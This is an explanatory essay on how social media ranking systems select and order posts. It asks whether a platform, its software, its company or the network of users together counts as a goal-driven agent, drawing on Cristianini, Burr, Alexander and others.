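# Are recommendation-driven platforms agents that use their users?

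## How a platform decides what each user sees

Platforms such as Reddit, Facebook, TikTok and X are online services where people post material and view and react to what others post. Users post far more than anyone could read, so each platform runs a ranking system (also called a recommender system), software that selects a small number of items for each user and puts them in order. Most ranking systems order items by the activity they are likely to produce, such as clicks, comments or time spent watching. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's services, which include Facebook and Instagram, according to its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

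Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a recommendation-driven platform is an agent and whether it uses people to bring about an outcome. "Agent" here has the broad sense of a system that selects actions in a way that tends to bring about some outcome. Some hold that a platform and its users together form one agent. Others attribute agency to the ranking software, to the company that owns it, or only to the users. All four views depend on claims about how the platform works.

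### The path of one post

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street to a neighbourhood group on Facebook, and a member of the group opens the app an hour later. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the system first gathers all the posts from the friends, pages and groups she follows, except those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. Meta's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) put this pool at more than a thousand posts per person. A lightweight model then cuts it to about 500. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) points out that this step, which engineers call candidate generation, can be crude because it only has to select posts, not order them. It means the slower models don't have to run on every post while the user waits.

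Heavier models then estimate how likely this member is to have various reactions to each remaining post. One of Meta's models estimates the chance that she will scroll past a post, based partly on the post's position in the feed, her average time on each post and how often she has hurried past the same friend's posts in the last week. A formula combines the estimates into one relevance score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score. It then breaks up runs of the same kind of post, such as several videos in a row.

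Posts from accounts that a user does not follow need a different first step, because the platform has to search everyone's posts to find them. The published code for X's "For You" feed (X, 2026) converts the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A single model then ranks these posts together with those from followed accounts.

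The estimates rest mostly on other people's behaviour. Narayanan summarises the method as asking how users like this one reacted to posts like this one. Its oldest large-scale form is collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from the recorded choices of many others. Amazon used it in the late 1990s to show customers what other buyers of the same item had also bought. A later refinement starts with a huge, mostly blank table of users and items and looks for hidden attributes that would explain the entries it does have. Given enough film ratings, it recovers something like genres without being given genre labels. Present systems use other techniques but rely on the same kind of data. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

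According to Narayanan, the ranking models rely on patterns in behaviour and use very little human knowledge of what makes a good recommendation. Companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise goes into the design of the apps. The models are not especially good at predicting how any one person will react. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks the models are powerful in the aggregate, where small differences in predicted reaction determine which posts reach millions of people.

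The member of the neighbourhood group pauses over the flood photograph and leaves a comment. The system logs both actions, along with the posts she ignored, and engineers use such logs to retrain the models. The logs cover only posts the system showed. People also give more attention to whatever is at the top, so engineers have to separate a post's appeal from the effect of its position. A system that shows only safe choices collects no data on a user's other interests, so platforms mix in some less certain ones. Narayanan notes that TikTok does this a lot.

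### The weighted score

Engagement is measured activity, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits. Narayanan uses the word more narrowly, for any score that depends only on what a user does from moment to moment. He explains that a company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether people still use the app next year, but no one can measure what a single post contributes to either. Ranking therefore uses engagement as a proxy for these larger goals, because signals such as likes arrive within seconds.

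The objective of a ranking system is the quantity that its engineers train or tune it to increase. On most platforms this is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls the value model:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The weights a platform gives to predicted reactions can change the order of posts. In an invented example, post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a comment. If a comment is worth 15 likes, A scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35 and B scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.06 = 0.95, so B goes first. If a comment is worth one like, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.11, so A goes first. They tie when a comment is worth three likes. Staff can therefore reverse the order by changing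 one number, even when the reader, the posts and the predictions stay the same. Facebook's staff made such a change in 2018, when they gave comments and reshares far more weight than likes.

People often use "the algorithm" to mean both the prediction models and the sorting step. In a system of this design, engineers train the models to be accurate, so correctly predicting that a user will be bored counts as much as correctly predicting that she will be delighted. The training does not reward getting more likes. The push towards engagement comes from the sorting step, which puts the highest scores on top, and from the people who choose the weights.

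A ranking system also has a horizon, which is how far ahead it counts the effects of a recommendation. In the invented case, the horizon is one reaction to one post. Engineers can train models over longer horizons, and they can also take later effects into account through A/B tests. Staff give a randomly selected group of users a changed version of the system, leave a control group on the old version, and compare the groups' behaviour, such as how many people open the app on a given day. Narayanan reports that in early 2021 Facebook trained models to recognise posts that surveyed users had classed as "bad for the world", so that it could move them down the feed. The first successful model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one.

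Most such tests are too short to catch slow effects. Platforms make many changes in six months, and few companies will wait that long to evaluate one of them. When Facebook did wait, it found that more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

### Reddit before and after personalisation

A feed can do without prediction altogether. For years Reddit published the code that ordered its "hot" posts, and alfg (2012), in *Reddit ranking algorithm*, a programmer's transcription, preserves the formula. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes it amounts to this:

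score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (seconds from a fixed date in 2005 to the time of posting) ÷ 45,000

Each tenfold rise in net votes adds 1 to a post's score, and so does being posted 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. A post with 1,000 net votes therefore ties with one that has 100 and was posted 12.5 hours later, and with one that has 10 and was posted 25 hours later. If a post has more downvotes than upvotes, the formula subtracts the recency term instead of adding it, and the post drops below every post with a positive net vote total.

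No term in the formula refers to the reader. Two people who opened the same list at the same moment saw the same order, whatever either had clicked on before. Their reactions could change the order only through votes, and everyone's votes counted equally. Even so, the formula can look purposeful. In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Miller uses a simple model of what a post is worth to a visitor to show that the formula's ordering is close to the best possible for people who reload the page every 5.43 hours. He adds that this is true whether or not the designers knew it. A fixed rule can thus fit a goal rather well even though nothing in it checks progress towards that goal, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring goals from behaviour.

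Reddit's "Best" sort for the home feed had used votes, the age of posts and the time a person spent in a community, but the company announced that on mobile it would use machine learning to give each user a more personal order, according to Social Media Today. Reddit's 2024 job advertisement, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Core Relevance*, was for someone to improve the home feed's recommendations while "prioritizing long-term user growth and retention". On its October 2025 earnings call, Reddit (2025) said that one of its biggest priorities was to gain app users by improving their experience and so retaining more of them. According to StatementDog's transcript of that call (2025), the company also promised new users a "dynamic personalized home feed" as part of an effort to turn casual visitors into daily ones. These statements describe what the company hopes the feed will achieve, but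 not which reactions the models predict or how much weight each one gets.

In *"Explainable" AI*, the blogger noenthuda describes the labels that Reddit attaches to posts in the home feed, such as "popular in your country". He complains that the feed got worse the more he tried to tune it.

### What Meta, X and TikTok disclose

Meta publishes longer lists. For posts from accounts a user does not follow, the list in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, also updated in June 2026, includes predictions of how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, send it privately through another app, take a screenshot of it, or join a group. The company describes the aim both as showing people what they will find "most relevant and valuable" and as selecting what they are "most likely to engage with", and it uses the two descriptions interchangeably.

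In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta concedes that models for Reels, Facebook's short videos, favour material with high short-term value and miss people's real interests when they are trained only on likes, shares and watch time. Its engineers began surveying randomly selected users, asking them to rate from one to five how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. They trained a small additional model on the answers to predict how the far larger number of users who never saw the survey would have responded. When the new model marked a video as a true interest, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the company's older rules of thumb. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

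The survey adds something other than clicks to the score, but it is less clear how much this changes the objective. The new estimate is one input among others and gives a video what Meta calls a "modest boost". The survey question concerns the video just watched, so the time horizon remains short, and a video can match a person's interests on an evening when she would rather have been asleep. Meta also counts higher engagement and retention among the method's successes. Both rose along with the ratings, so the test does not show what the company would do if higher ratings came with lower engagement or retention.

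X has published more of its system than any other platform. The code it released in May 2026 predicts fifteen actions for each post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a video view and "dwell", which means pausing on the post. Four of the fifteen are negative reactions: marking the post as uninteresting, muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is again a weighted sum, in which actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights. If post B in the invented example also had a 0.01 chance of being reported, and a report counted as −100 likes, its score would fall from 0.95 to −0.05 and post A would rank first.

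The actual weights are harder to find. When the company, then called Twitter, released an earlier version in 2023, the accompanying notes included numbers. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, interpreted them as making a like worth half a retweet and a reply that drew a response from the post's author worth 75 retweets. The 2026 release omits the exact weights, according to Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again*, though this is a slight source. The omission matters because, as the invented case shows, a list of predicted actions without weights does not determine which post ranks higher. Dwell is now on the list, although the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praised the older formula for apparently leaving it out, because people pause over trashy posts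 that they would never choose to share. LinkedIn's feed also optimises for long pauses on a post, along with likes, comments and shares, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

TikTok's system is the least open of the large ones. According to Narayanan's 2023 description, it combines likes, comments and playing time, and whether a person watched a video to the end is a strong signal. He suspects that this signal helped keep very short videos dominant after TikTok dropped its limit on length, since people finish short videos more often. Users don't have to choose a video to give TikTok information, because it can learn from their swipes and how long they watch before swiping.

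### Large language models in the feed

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text. It is attractive for ranking because it can assess a post that nobody has reacted to yet. According to an explanation in Briefly's *'Not a big part of the work'*, a model that learns from likes and watch time is backward-looking and cannot account for new content.

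Companies use the phrase loosely, and some of what they announce is more modest than it sounds. X says that a "Grok-based transformer" does all the difficult work in its feed, Grok being the language model of its sister company xAI. X took only the design of the network from Grok. The ranking model uses that design to predict the probability of each of the fifteen reactions from a sequence of the user's past actions. X also says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning that engineers no longer specify which properties of a post or a user should count towards relevance. The feed still uses weights on the fifteen reactions, filters for muted words and a rule against too many posts by one author. Separate software in the same release sorts posts by category and detects spam.

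Meta's use of language models in ranking changed during 2026. In the spring, according to Briefly, they did not yet play a meaningful part in ranking posts and advertisements. By the July earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg was "very optimistic" about building them into the recommendation systems of Instagram and Facebook (Meta, 2026). Longport, a broker that summarised the call, reports that language models now process every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels, and that agents built on them help engineers to judge the quality of content and test changes to the ranking. The second use bears more on the question of agency. In the invented case, a member of staff chose the number 15. If software comes to propose and test such numbers, it will be harder to distinguish the company's decisions from the system's operation. There is even less evidence about Reddit, where a 2026 job advertisement,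 *Senior Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Feed Relevance*, mentions "GenAI-powered recommendations" for its feeds.

### From attention to revenue

Advertisers pay for most of this. A platform places advertisements between posts, so a user who stays longer sees more of them, and the company can sell each showing, called an impression. A second set of models predicts which advertisement a given user will click on or buy from, and better predictions make each impression worth more. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2026 its impressions rose by 10% on the year before and its average price per advertisement rose by 14%, which together would raise advertising revenue by about 25%. Its total revenue rose by 26%, to $64.6 billion.

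On its third-quarter earnings call, Meta (2025) credited better recommendations with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based service. In an engineering post on its Adaptive Ranking Model, Meta (2026) reported that a new model for choosing advertisements, comparable in size to a language model, had raised clicks by 5% and purchases and other "conversions" by 3% among the users it targeted on Instagram. Meta produced these figures about its own products and presented the first set to investors, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute. The Desk (2025) reported that user activity also directly drives advertising revenue at Reddit, where advertising is the main source of income.

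The most engaging post does not always bring in the most revenue, however. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, a study of Reddit's news feed, Moehring (2023) observes that managers have to balance total engagement against the quality of what they promote, because advertisers do not want their brands beside certain material and policymakers are watching.

### Three candidates

Platforms select what billions of people see, and the selection tends to raise engagement. The agent, if there is one, might be the ranking system. This is the software that gathers, predicts, scores and sorts, and it put post B above post A. The agent might also be the company, including its staff, managers and decision rules. People at the company chose the weight of 15, and they run the A/B tests and sell the advertisements.

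The last candidate is the whole network, which consists of the ranking system, the company's computers and staff, and the users. Users belong in it because they write the posts and the models learn from their reactions. Narayanan gives a reason to take this larger unit seriously when he argues that many familiar effects of social media come from the algorithm and human nature together, rather than from either alone. People say that Twitter's users are too negative, or that its algorithm rewards negativity, and in his view each complaint describes half of a feedback loop that researchers cannot yet fully observe. His argument is about what causes these effects, which doesn't settle whether the network is an agent. Traffic jams also emerge from the interaction of many parts, and few people would call them agents, so anyone who thinks the whole network is an agent has to explain what else makes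 it one.

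## The view that a platform and its users form one intelligent agent

*The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) makes the most detailed case for treating a platform and its users as one agent. It argues that a recommendation algorithm and its users can together form a single agent with a goal that the users need not share or know about. The argument rests on definitions so broad that even a thermostat counts as an agent. This breadth makes it possible to describe software, people and organisations in the same terms, but it also leads to most of the objections.

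### From thermostats to social machines

They define an agent as any system that can choose among several actions, where the choice affects something in its environment. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its choices, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with the environment. If an outside controller picks the actions, the agent is "heteronomous". *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a longer draft of the argument by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, gives examples that differ from ordinary usage. It classes a thermostat as autonomous, because it turns the heating on or off according to the temperature it registers, but not an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions, at least in that role.

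An autonomous agent is also goal-driven if an observer can model it as choosing actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The agent only has to do better on average than random choice at bringing about some outcome, which then counts as its goal. It doesn't have to calculate expected utility or choose perfectly.

The two invented posts from the account of Facebook's feed, which scored 0.35 and 0.95 when a comment was worth 15 likes, show how little this requires. A feed that picked its top post by coin toss would average 0.65, while a feed that sorts by score gets 0.95 every time. If its predictions are roughly right, the sorting feed beats chance at producing weighted engagement, so weighted engagement is its goal.

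Cristianini and colleagues call an agent intelligent if it autonomously makes informed decisions in pursuit of a goal. Like Alan Turing, they treat intelligence as a matter of behaviour. Someone else may have given the agent its goal. All American eels migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but Cristianini and colleagues count each one as autonomous because it responds to its own situation on the way. A company can likewise decide that a feed should hold people's attention and leave the system to work out which posts will hold each person's attention.

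Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, introduced the term "social machine" with Mark Fischetti in *Weaving the Web* (1999). He hoped that people would do the creative work while machines handled the administration. Cristianini and colleagues use the term less hopefully, for any machine in which humans carry out some of the tasks and a standard interface limits what they can do and how they can communicate. Assembly lines and bureaucracies that run on paper forms are examples. Digital platforms can include billions of participants and move information between them almost instantly.

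Cristianini and colleagues class Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a heteronomous social machine, meaning one directed from outside, and YouTube's recommender as an autonomous one. Mechanical Turk is a website where businesses pay people to do small tasks, such as typing up thousands of handwritten receipts. The customer specifies the task, and the site distributes the receipts and monitors the work. The workers know what the task is, though they may not know what the data is for. On YouTube, nobody specifies which videos to show a particular person. The system records what she watches and for how long, and what she ignores. It uses this record both to steer her and to decide how to treat new users and new videos. An outsider may have set the system's goal, such as more advertising revenue, but the system chooses its own actions.

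They then claim that the intelligence of such a system lies in the interaction of all its parts, not in the algorithm or the users alone. No single part directs the whole, just as no single ant directs a colony and no single neuron directs a brain.

The claim that users are part of the agent is the least secure step in the argument. The software needs its users, but that does not make them part of it, just as rain is not part of the farmer who needs it. One could draw the boundary around the software and treat users as the environment it senses and acts on, as Cristianini and Ladyman did in an earlier paper with Christopher Burr. To include the users, one has to show that they do some of the choosing. Collaborative filtering gives a reason to think they do. When a system recommends a film because people with similar histories watched it to the end, those people judged it worth watching, and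 the software passed on their judgement. According to the 2021 paper, platforms delegate to users the decisions for which no algorithm exists. This reason is weaker now than it was in 2021 because platforms are bringing in language models, and the more of the judging these models take over, the weaker the case for counting users as parts of the agent.

### The ESP game

The clearest example of such a machine is an online game from 2003. Computers could not yet reliably tell what was in a picture, and paying people to label the web's images would have been expensive. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish describe how they got people to label images for fun.

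The game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Each types words that the other cannot see. When both have typed the same word, they score points and move to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to agree on as many of 15 images as they can. They are told only to "think like each other", not to describe the image, and the game's name refers to extrasensory perception. But because the image is all they have in common, describing it is the easiest way to match. If one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and "purse", the game records "purse" as a label.

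"Purse" then becomes a taboo word for that image, and the next pair has to agree on a different word. Pairs tend to agree first on general words, such as "man" or "picture", so banning these pushes later pairs towards more specific ones. When many pairs give up on an image, the software retires it for several months.

In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, a little over four per image. Thirty-three of them played more than 1,000 games. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing continuously for 31 days could give one label to every image in Google's index. Cristianini and colleagues present this projection as an experimental result, in which 5,000 people accurately labelled over 400 million images in a month.

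Even by the smaller figures, players who wanted points produced a large set of labelled images, whether or not they cared about image search. Cristianini and colleagues compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people in a market bring about a result that none of them intended. They conclude that the game as a whole has a goal, increasingly reliable labels, that its players need not share.

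But the game's behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) describes a program that played Google's version without looking at the images, using only the taboo words and statistics about which labels tend to occur together. Given "car" and "suv", for instance, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". It matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. This worked because the scoring rewards labels that a stranger is likely to type. A player who recognises an oak gains nothing by typing "oak", because a stranger is more likely to type "tree" or "green". Of the images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man".

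An observer could therefore say that the game aimed at accurate labels, obvious labels, or agreement between strangers. Its designers wanted useful labels. To get more of them, Robertson and colleagues proposed awarding points in proportion to −log₂(p), where p is the probability their program gives a label before anyone types it. If the score equalled −log₂(p), a label with a probability of 1 in 2 would earn 1 point, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would earn 10. Players would still chase points, but the labels they agreed on would carry more information.

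Game theorists call this kind of work mechanism design, which means setting rules so that people who pursue their own interests produce a result the designer has chosen. Cristianini and colleagues note that it works for auctions and simple games, but that no general method exists for larger social machines. They also suggest that no human, including the designers, controls how platforms behave. That claim is too strong for a feed whose staff set the weights, but Facebook's experience with notifications suggests that designers can steer such a system without being able to predict how it will behave.

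### Reddit's volunteers and its text

Cristianini and Scantamburlo had already listed Reddit as a social machine in *On social machines for algorithmic regulation* (2019), before the 2021 paper. They grouped it with Wikipedia, where people choose to take part and nobody gives them tasks, but shared rules and software shape what they do.

Reddit consists of communities, called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. Suppose someone asks in a home-repair community why his boiler keeps losing pressure. Several people answer, and readers' votes move one answer to the top. Moderators delete an advertisement and a string of insults, partly with automatic filters they set up themselves. The participants need only want a working boiler or an orderly discussion, but together they produce a conversation already sorted by topic and, roughly, by quality.

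Companies that train language models pay for such text. Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, in the prospectus for its 2024 share offering. Google and OpenAI both announced agreements with Reddit that year. The person with the boiler has helped to train a chatbot, as the players of the ESP game helped to label images.

Von Ahn and Dabbish built their game to obtain the labels, whereas people had been writing on Reddit since 2005, long before there was a market in text for training chatbots. When the company signed the contracts, it seems to have simply found a buyer for a by-product, and people could go on posting and voting exactly as before. If the whole network is an agent, it is therefore hard to say whether it acquired a new goal at that point.

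*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) uses logs of moderators' actions to estimate that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, a typical rate for paid moderation in the United States, that comes to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The figure is a minimum, because logs miss much of what moderators do, such as discussing rules with one another. It also covers only the cost of hiring replacements, and Reddit would probably lose much more than that if its communities fell apart.

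Reddit came closer to finding out in 2023. In April it announced it would charge for its API, the channel through which outside software reads the site and posts to it. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, said the company should not have to give its data to the largest AI firms for free. The charges also applied to independent apps that many moderators relied on, and the developer of one of them, Apollo, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year. On 12 June, moderators closed thousands of communities to the public. Most planned to reopen after two days, but some stayed closed. Members of r/pics, one of the largest communities, voted to allow only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Other moderators classified their communities as adult, which kept advertisements off them.

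Reddit told moderators to reopen their communities and removed some who refused. The charges took effect in July, and Apollo shut down. In 2024 Reddit began requiring staff approval before moderators could make a public community private.

Cristianini and colleagues write that participants have no more control over such a system than cogs have over a machine. That may be true of one person who votes on one post, but several thousand groups of moderators had more control than that when they agreed on a date and shut down much of the site. A defender of the whole-network view can reply that internal conflict doesn't stop something being an agent, just as an autoimmune disease doesn't stop someone being a person. The way the protest ended is harder to explain on this view. Managers restored the site by giving orders and replacing people, not through ordinary interaction among users and software.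 This suggests that the company was acting on the rest of the network from a position of authority.

### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

If nobody in a system has the system's goal, an observer needs another way to discover it. Cristianini and colleagues borrow the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" from *What is cybernetics?* (2002) by Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. As Quality Digest explains the slogan, an observer should infer the purpose from the system's actions and the state they lead to. There is no point in naming a purpose that the system constantly fails to achieve. On eBay, each bidder wants to pay as little as possible and to hide how much he would pay. The auction tends to find the person who will pay the most, so that is its purpose, even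 though it conflicts with what every bidder wants.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" in 2025 and answered his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, but only carrying passengers is their purpose, and Alexander thinks that people need words for the difference. He imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. The department and the bus system both move people and emit gas, but they are clearly different kinds of thing. He also objects that the slogan makes failure impossible, since it implies that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure only two-thirds. He complains that in practice people pick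 whichever effect they like least and declare it to be the true purpose.

A platform's feed uses electricity, sells shoes, reunites old school friends and spreads angry rumours, and the slogan gives no reason to pick any one of these as the feed's purpose.

The 2021 definition of a goal includes a requirement to beat chance, which rules out some candidates. Using electricity is not a goal of the feed, for example, because a random feed would use about as much. But the requirement doesn't rule out side effects that go along with the goal. If angry posts attract more comments, a feed that selects for comments will spread anger better than chance, so spreading anger is also a goal under this definition.

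The best reply to Alexander is to keep using behaviour as evidence of a system's purpose, but to include what the system does when conditions change. One of his readers, Jared Peterson, quotes the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised watching a system for a while before deciding what it is for. Peterson adds that some systems seem to adapt when people push against them and carry on towards the same result. Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, asks whether the system would readily switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. Alexander applies a similar test to a hospital, which would eventually adopt a cheap and easy measure that raised its cure rate to 70% but would never adopt one to bring the rate back down to 66%. We can therefore predict what the hospital will do by assuming it aims to cure as many patients as possible, but not by assuming it aims to cure two-thirds.

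For a feed, these tests suggest that engagement is a goal and anger is a side effect. If engineers found a way to get the same number of comments with less anger, they would have good reason to use it. A change that kept the anger but lost the comments would probably fail an A/B test. Facebook tried a model that moved "bad for the world" posts down the feed. When the model reduced visits, the company settled for a weaker one, as one would expect if visits were a goal and harmful posts were a side effect it was willing to tolerate.

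However, the tests also weaken the case for the whole-network view. Alexander points out that it is not always clear what it would mean for a system to switch. A charity's staff, board and donors might happily stop paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would not, so the charity's purpose would depend on whose preferences count. In Facebook's trial, the company's staff decided which version to deploy. Users influenced the decision because the staff measured their visits, but they did not take part in it. There is therefore good evidence that somebody protects engagement, but it points to the company and its software.

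Some of the dispute is about words. Aashish Reddy defends a weaker version of the slogan in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He commented that a civil service may say it wants rapid change while rewarding caution, and that its purpose is then better judged by what it does. Alexander would say that its purpose is change and that bad incentives defeat it. They agree about the incentives and their effects.

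An older and deeper objection comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1953 that cybernetics assigns goals to things that may not have any, so the purposes it describes are only those the researcher put in. Papakyriakopoulos (2021), in *Political machines*, concedes the point but does not think it matters much, because he uses the idea of a social machine as a tool for studying and redesigning systems. A tool only has to be useful, so this defence does not support the claim that a platform really has a goal beyond those of its owners and users. The 2021 definition does not depend on that claim, since it requires only that an observer can model the system as goal-driven, though stricter tests of agency require more.

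### Whether the whole is intelligent

By the standard of Cristianini and colleagues, feeds are intelligent because they use information to do better than chance at reaching a goal. The researchers also give the example of an ant colony, which can move to a well-chosen new nest although no single ant is in charge. Biologists are comfortable calling this intelligent behaviour.

Human groups offer closer parallels. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navigation team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and another plotted them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. No sailor did the whole calculation, and the chart and instruments did some of it. Hutchins concluded that the team had cognitive properties that its members lacked. Sailors, however,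 know that they are fixing the ship's position, and they can ask for another bearing when one looks wrong. Most people who scroll past a video don't know what their scrolling contributes to, so they can't correct the result in the same way.

To measure the intelligence of groups, Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave small groups a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one tended to do well on others, the same pattern from which psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals. The members' intelligence only weakly predicted the group's performance. But Bates and Gupta (2017) ran similar experiments and found that members' IQ explained most of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled results from more than a thousand groups and again found one. Whoever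 is right, these groups were a few people who knew they were working together, so the results are weak evidence about billions of strangers connected by a ranking system.

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these can do things that no individual can (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*). For him, an intelligent system is mainly one that monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to an internal logic. One of his examples is the Japanese practice of kaizen, in which factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and used it to improve their own step.

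Weyl thinks social media damages collective intelligence, though he might seem a natural ally of the whole-network view. Groups coordinate through common knowledge, which is what everyone knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs out loud. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025), he worries that people on fractured platforms misjudge what their opponents believe, so that a society of well-informed individuals becomes less able to act together. On this view, a platform could predict its users' next actions very well and still make them less intelligent as a group. He proposes labeling posts with the communities that endorse or reject them.

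Alexander doubts that groups are intelligent in the way a much cleverer individual would be. In *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015), he argues that no number of chimpanzees could learn to write by forming a team, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could combine to beat a chess grandmaster. He does accept that organisations pursue goals. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he classes corporations as "non-human optimizers" and remarks that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, since it consists of humans who know this, but has no incentive to do anything about it.

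The explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that organisations can far outdo individuals at work that divides into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. They do much worse when one mind has to hold the whole problem. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, although Einstein did.

The argument is persuasive against the claim that platforms are already superintelligent in every respect, but it does little to weaken the 2021 paper, which claims only that platforms do better than chance at achieving a goal. Choosing posts is also work that can be divided among many people. Millions of users each decide whether a video is worth finishing, and the software combines their decisions, so no one needs to be a genius. The whole network may therefore be far better than any editor at predicting what will hold a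 stranger's attention, but no better than its cleverest member at judging whether a video deserves that attention.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a different doubt in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined giving everyone in China a radio and simple instructions, so that for an hour each person did the job of one neuron and the population together controlled an artificial body. The system would be organised like a human brain and behave like a person. Block thought it very doubtful that the nation would have experiences of its own, such as pain, in addition to whatever its citizens felt. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind is only a matter of having the right organisation.

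A platform is much less like a brain than Block's nation is, since nobody has arranged its users to copy one. If his doubt that the nation has a mind is justified, it applies with more force to Reddit or Facebook. But a system can be competent without a mind, as a chess program is. Cristianini and colleagues could agree with Block and still hold that a platform and its users pursue engagement intelligently. They could not then say that the platform wants its users' attention in the way a person wants something and is disappointed not to get it.

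## The view that the ranking algorithm is the agent

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) treats the software alone as the agent. The software chooses what to show a user, and its reward depends on what the user does next. The user is part of the software's environment, just as an opponent is part of a chess program's environment. Three years later, Cristianini and Ladyman counted users as parts of the agent.

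The software has a model of its environment, uses the model to pick actions that serve its goal, and updates the model based on the results. Its designers choose the goal and keep it fixed. In the paper's main example, the goal is a high click-through rate, the share of recommended items that people click. This view doesn't require users to do any of the agent's choosing, because it treats what the software learns from their clicks as information about its environment.

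### Ways of influencing a user

Burr and colleagues describe both the software and the user as choosing, roughly, the action with the highest expected utility. They classify influence by the part of the user's choice it affects. Coercion removes options, as when an app won't play a video until the user watches an advertisement. Deception gives her false beliefs about an option, as a misleading headline does. They call everything else persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. In trading, the software offers something she wants and gets a click in return, so both gain. Nudging relies on predictable habits of mind, such as accepting whatever is already selected, and may or may not leave her better off.

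None of these changes the user's beliefs or values. Burr and colleagues also consider "second-order effects", in which long use changes how likely she thinks outcomes are or how much she values them. The software may cause such changes even if it is rewarded only for immediate clicks. An exchange with a search engine ends once the question is answered, but a video that leaves someone wanting another prolongs the exchange, and the cycle can reinforce itself.

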